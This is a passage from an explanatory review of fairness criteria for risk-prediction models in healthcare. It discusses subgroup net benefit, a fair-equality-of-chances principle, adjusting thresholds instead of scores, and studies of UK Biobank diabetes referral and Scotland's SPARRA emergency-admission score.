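This changes the conclusion about the hospital with 40 places. Suppose that the treatment prevents half of all cases and that a needless treatment does as much harm as a useful one does good. Without any treatment, the subgroup net benefit is 0.33 for group A and 0.67 for group B. Selecting by risk alone raises these figures to 0.48 and 0.68. The two-to-one rule gives 0.45 and 0.70, and demographic parity gives 0.42 and 0.71. Selecting by risk alone fails the 2023 test, but it does the most for group A, which is worse off because it starts with twice as much illness. Shares of places alone would have suggested that group B was losing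 out.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied their measure to about 478,000 people in UK Biobank, a large health research database. They used a model to decide who would be referred to a diabetes prevention programme, with referral for anyone whose predicted five-year risk was at least 15%. With no programme, the measure was 9,801 per 10,000 for white people and 9,380 for Asian people, who develop diabetes more often. Using a model that included ethnicity raised these values to 9,808 and 9,435. Without ethnicity, the model underestimated Asian people's risk, and they would have gained 23 points instead of 55.

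*Designing equitable algorithms* makes a similar comparison in terms of patients. If a diabetes score leaves out race and ethnicity, nearly 14% of Asian patients miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients get one that does them more harm than good on average. Poor calibration within groups leads to poor screening decisions here, which supports the first half of the 2023 standard.

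Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also considered referring a random 5% of people. This narrowed the gap between Asian and white people by 25 points, but only by making both groups worse off.

Their second study concerned lung cancer scans. If the health service could scan only 3% of people, it would have to choose between the greatest total benefit and the greatest benefit for the most deprived fifth of the population. Among the policies worth considering, the total benefit varied by only 0.8 points per 10,000, while the benefit to the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2. Favouring deprived areas would therefore reduce the total benefit very little. These are modelled benefits, which assume that the treatment works as well for everyone as it did in earlier research. If it worked less well for one group, that group would gain less than calculated.

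In *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026) extend the approach by proposing to train a model to maximise a smoothed version of net benefit at chosen thresholds, rather than to fit the outcomes as well as possible. This is almost the opposite of what Petersen and colleagues recommend, because the intended use shapes the scores from the start.

### Equal chances for equal claims

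Net benefit adds up gains and losses regardless of who ought to have them. In *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) begin by asking who ought to receive these gains and losses. Under their principle, explained in the previous section, people who are equal in whatever justifies a benefit (J) should have the same expected benefit, whatever their group.

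The principle applies only to socially important groups, such as those defined by race or sex. If people born on odd dates happen to do better than equally deserving people born on even dates, some people are unlucky, but that does not make the procedure unfair.

Suppose a city gives families money to keep their children in school, and the money should go to exactly the children who would otherwise drop out. The principle then requires those children to have the same chance of receiving it whatever their race, and likewise for the children who would have stayed. If Black children are more likely than white children to drop out without the money, white recipients will on average be less likely to do so than Black recipients. Loi and colleagues find this somewhat counterintuitive but accept it, because every criterion has some counterintuitive consequence.

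In the hospital example, the principle gives opposite answers depending on J, the property that justifies treatment. If J is whether a person will in fact fall ill, selecting by risk is unfair, because 49% of the people who will fall ill in group A get treated and only 10% in group B. If J is the person's risk, the same selection is fair, because everyone above 0.80 gets treated and nobody below it does. Comparing epistemic value cannot detect the first kind of unfairness, but the principle does not determine which J is right.

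The principle is also weak enough that a lottery for the 40 places would satisfy it, whatever J was. The lottery would reach only about 20 people who will fall ill, compared with 36 when the hospital selects by risk. Loi and colleagues therefore offer the principle as a necessary condition of fairness and accept that efficiency may outweigh it. They also say that equal error rates and equal predictive values follow from it only in rather special cases. Even a treatment that helps people who would fall ill and harms those who would not is more complicated, because the benefit depends on both the decision and the outcome.

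### Changing the rule and keeping the score

Under all these standards, a decision based on perfectly accurate scores can count as unfair. Hedden replies that the unfairness in such cases may lie in how people use the predictions or in the surrounding society, and that the remedy should be applied there. He compares this to a city's rush-hour driving charge, which falls hardest on poorer workers. Exempting them would weaken the scheme, so the city would do better to keep the charge and cut their income tax. Similarly, a court or hospital can keep the scores unchanged and set different thresholds for different groups.

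Under the two-to-one rule for the 40 places, the hospital keeps the true risks and puts the ranking in a separate list, so a doctor can still tell a patient in group B that their risk is 63%. If a developer instead built the rule into the scores, that patient would need the same score as someone in group A with a risk of 86%, and at least one of them would be misinformed. Petersen and colleagues similarly suggest giving users both a risk and a recommended ranking, though they warn that people already find risks alone hard to use well.

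Hedden adds that no statistical criterion becomes a requirement of fairness just because violating it sometimes does harm. Whether a violation harms a group depends on the payoffs, which change from one use to another.

But changing the threshold cannot supply missing information. In the blood-test example, the hospital could lower the threshold for group B until it treated half of each group. Of those treated, 90% in group A would have the disease, compared with only 60% in group B. The groups would have equal numbers of treatment places, but group B would still have more people treated needlessly and more sick people left untreated.

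Hedden also admits that his remedy may be unavailable. Separate thresholds are controversial, and a company that sells a model usually can't dictate how its customers use it. He accepts that in such cases there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon even a fair model, as a second-best solution.

SPARRA, a risk score used nationally in Scotland, estimates the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year for about 80% of the population. General practitioners use it to decide who might need extra care. *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* (Thoma, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) compared scores from May 2016 with outcomes for 4.3 million people over the following year. The scores were well calibrated across groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation and place of residence. But at any given threshold, the share of low-scoring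 people who had an emergency varied widely between groups, as did the share of high-scoring people who did not.

Part of the reason is that some emergencies are easier to foresee. Warning signs of heart and lung emergencies tend to appear in a patient's records, so a group whose emergencies are mostly of other kinds will have more unexpected ones. Thoma and colleagues want doctors to know about these differences, partly so that doctors don't avoid the score without good reason. They do not suggest altering the scores to even out the differences.

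Their thresholds were hypothetical, since each practice decides what to do with a high score. The study therefore measures how well SPARRA predicted emergencies. It does not show whether the extra care prevented any emergencies or which groups received that care. Answering those questions would require records of what the doctors did and a comparison with similar patients whose doctors did not have the score.
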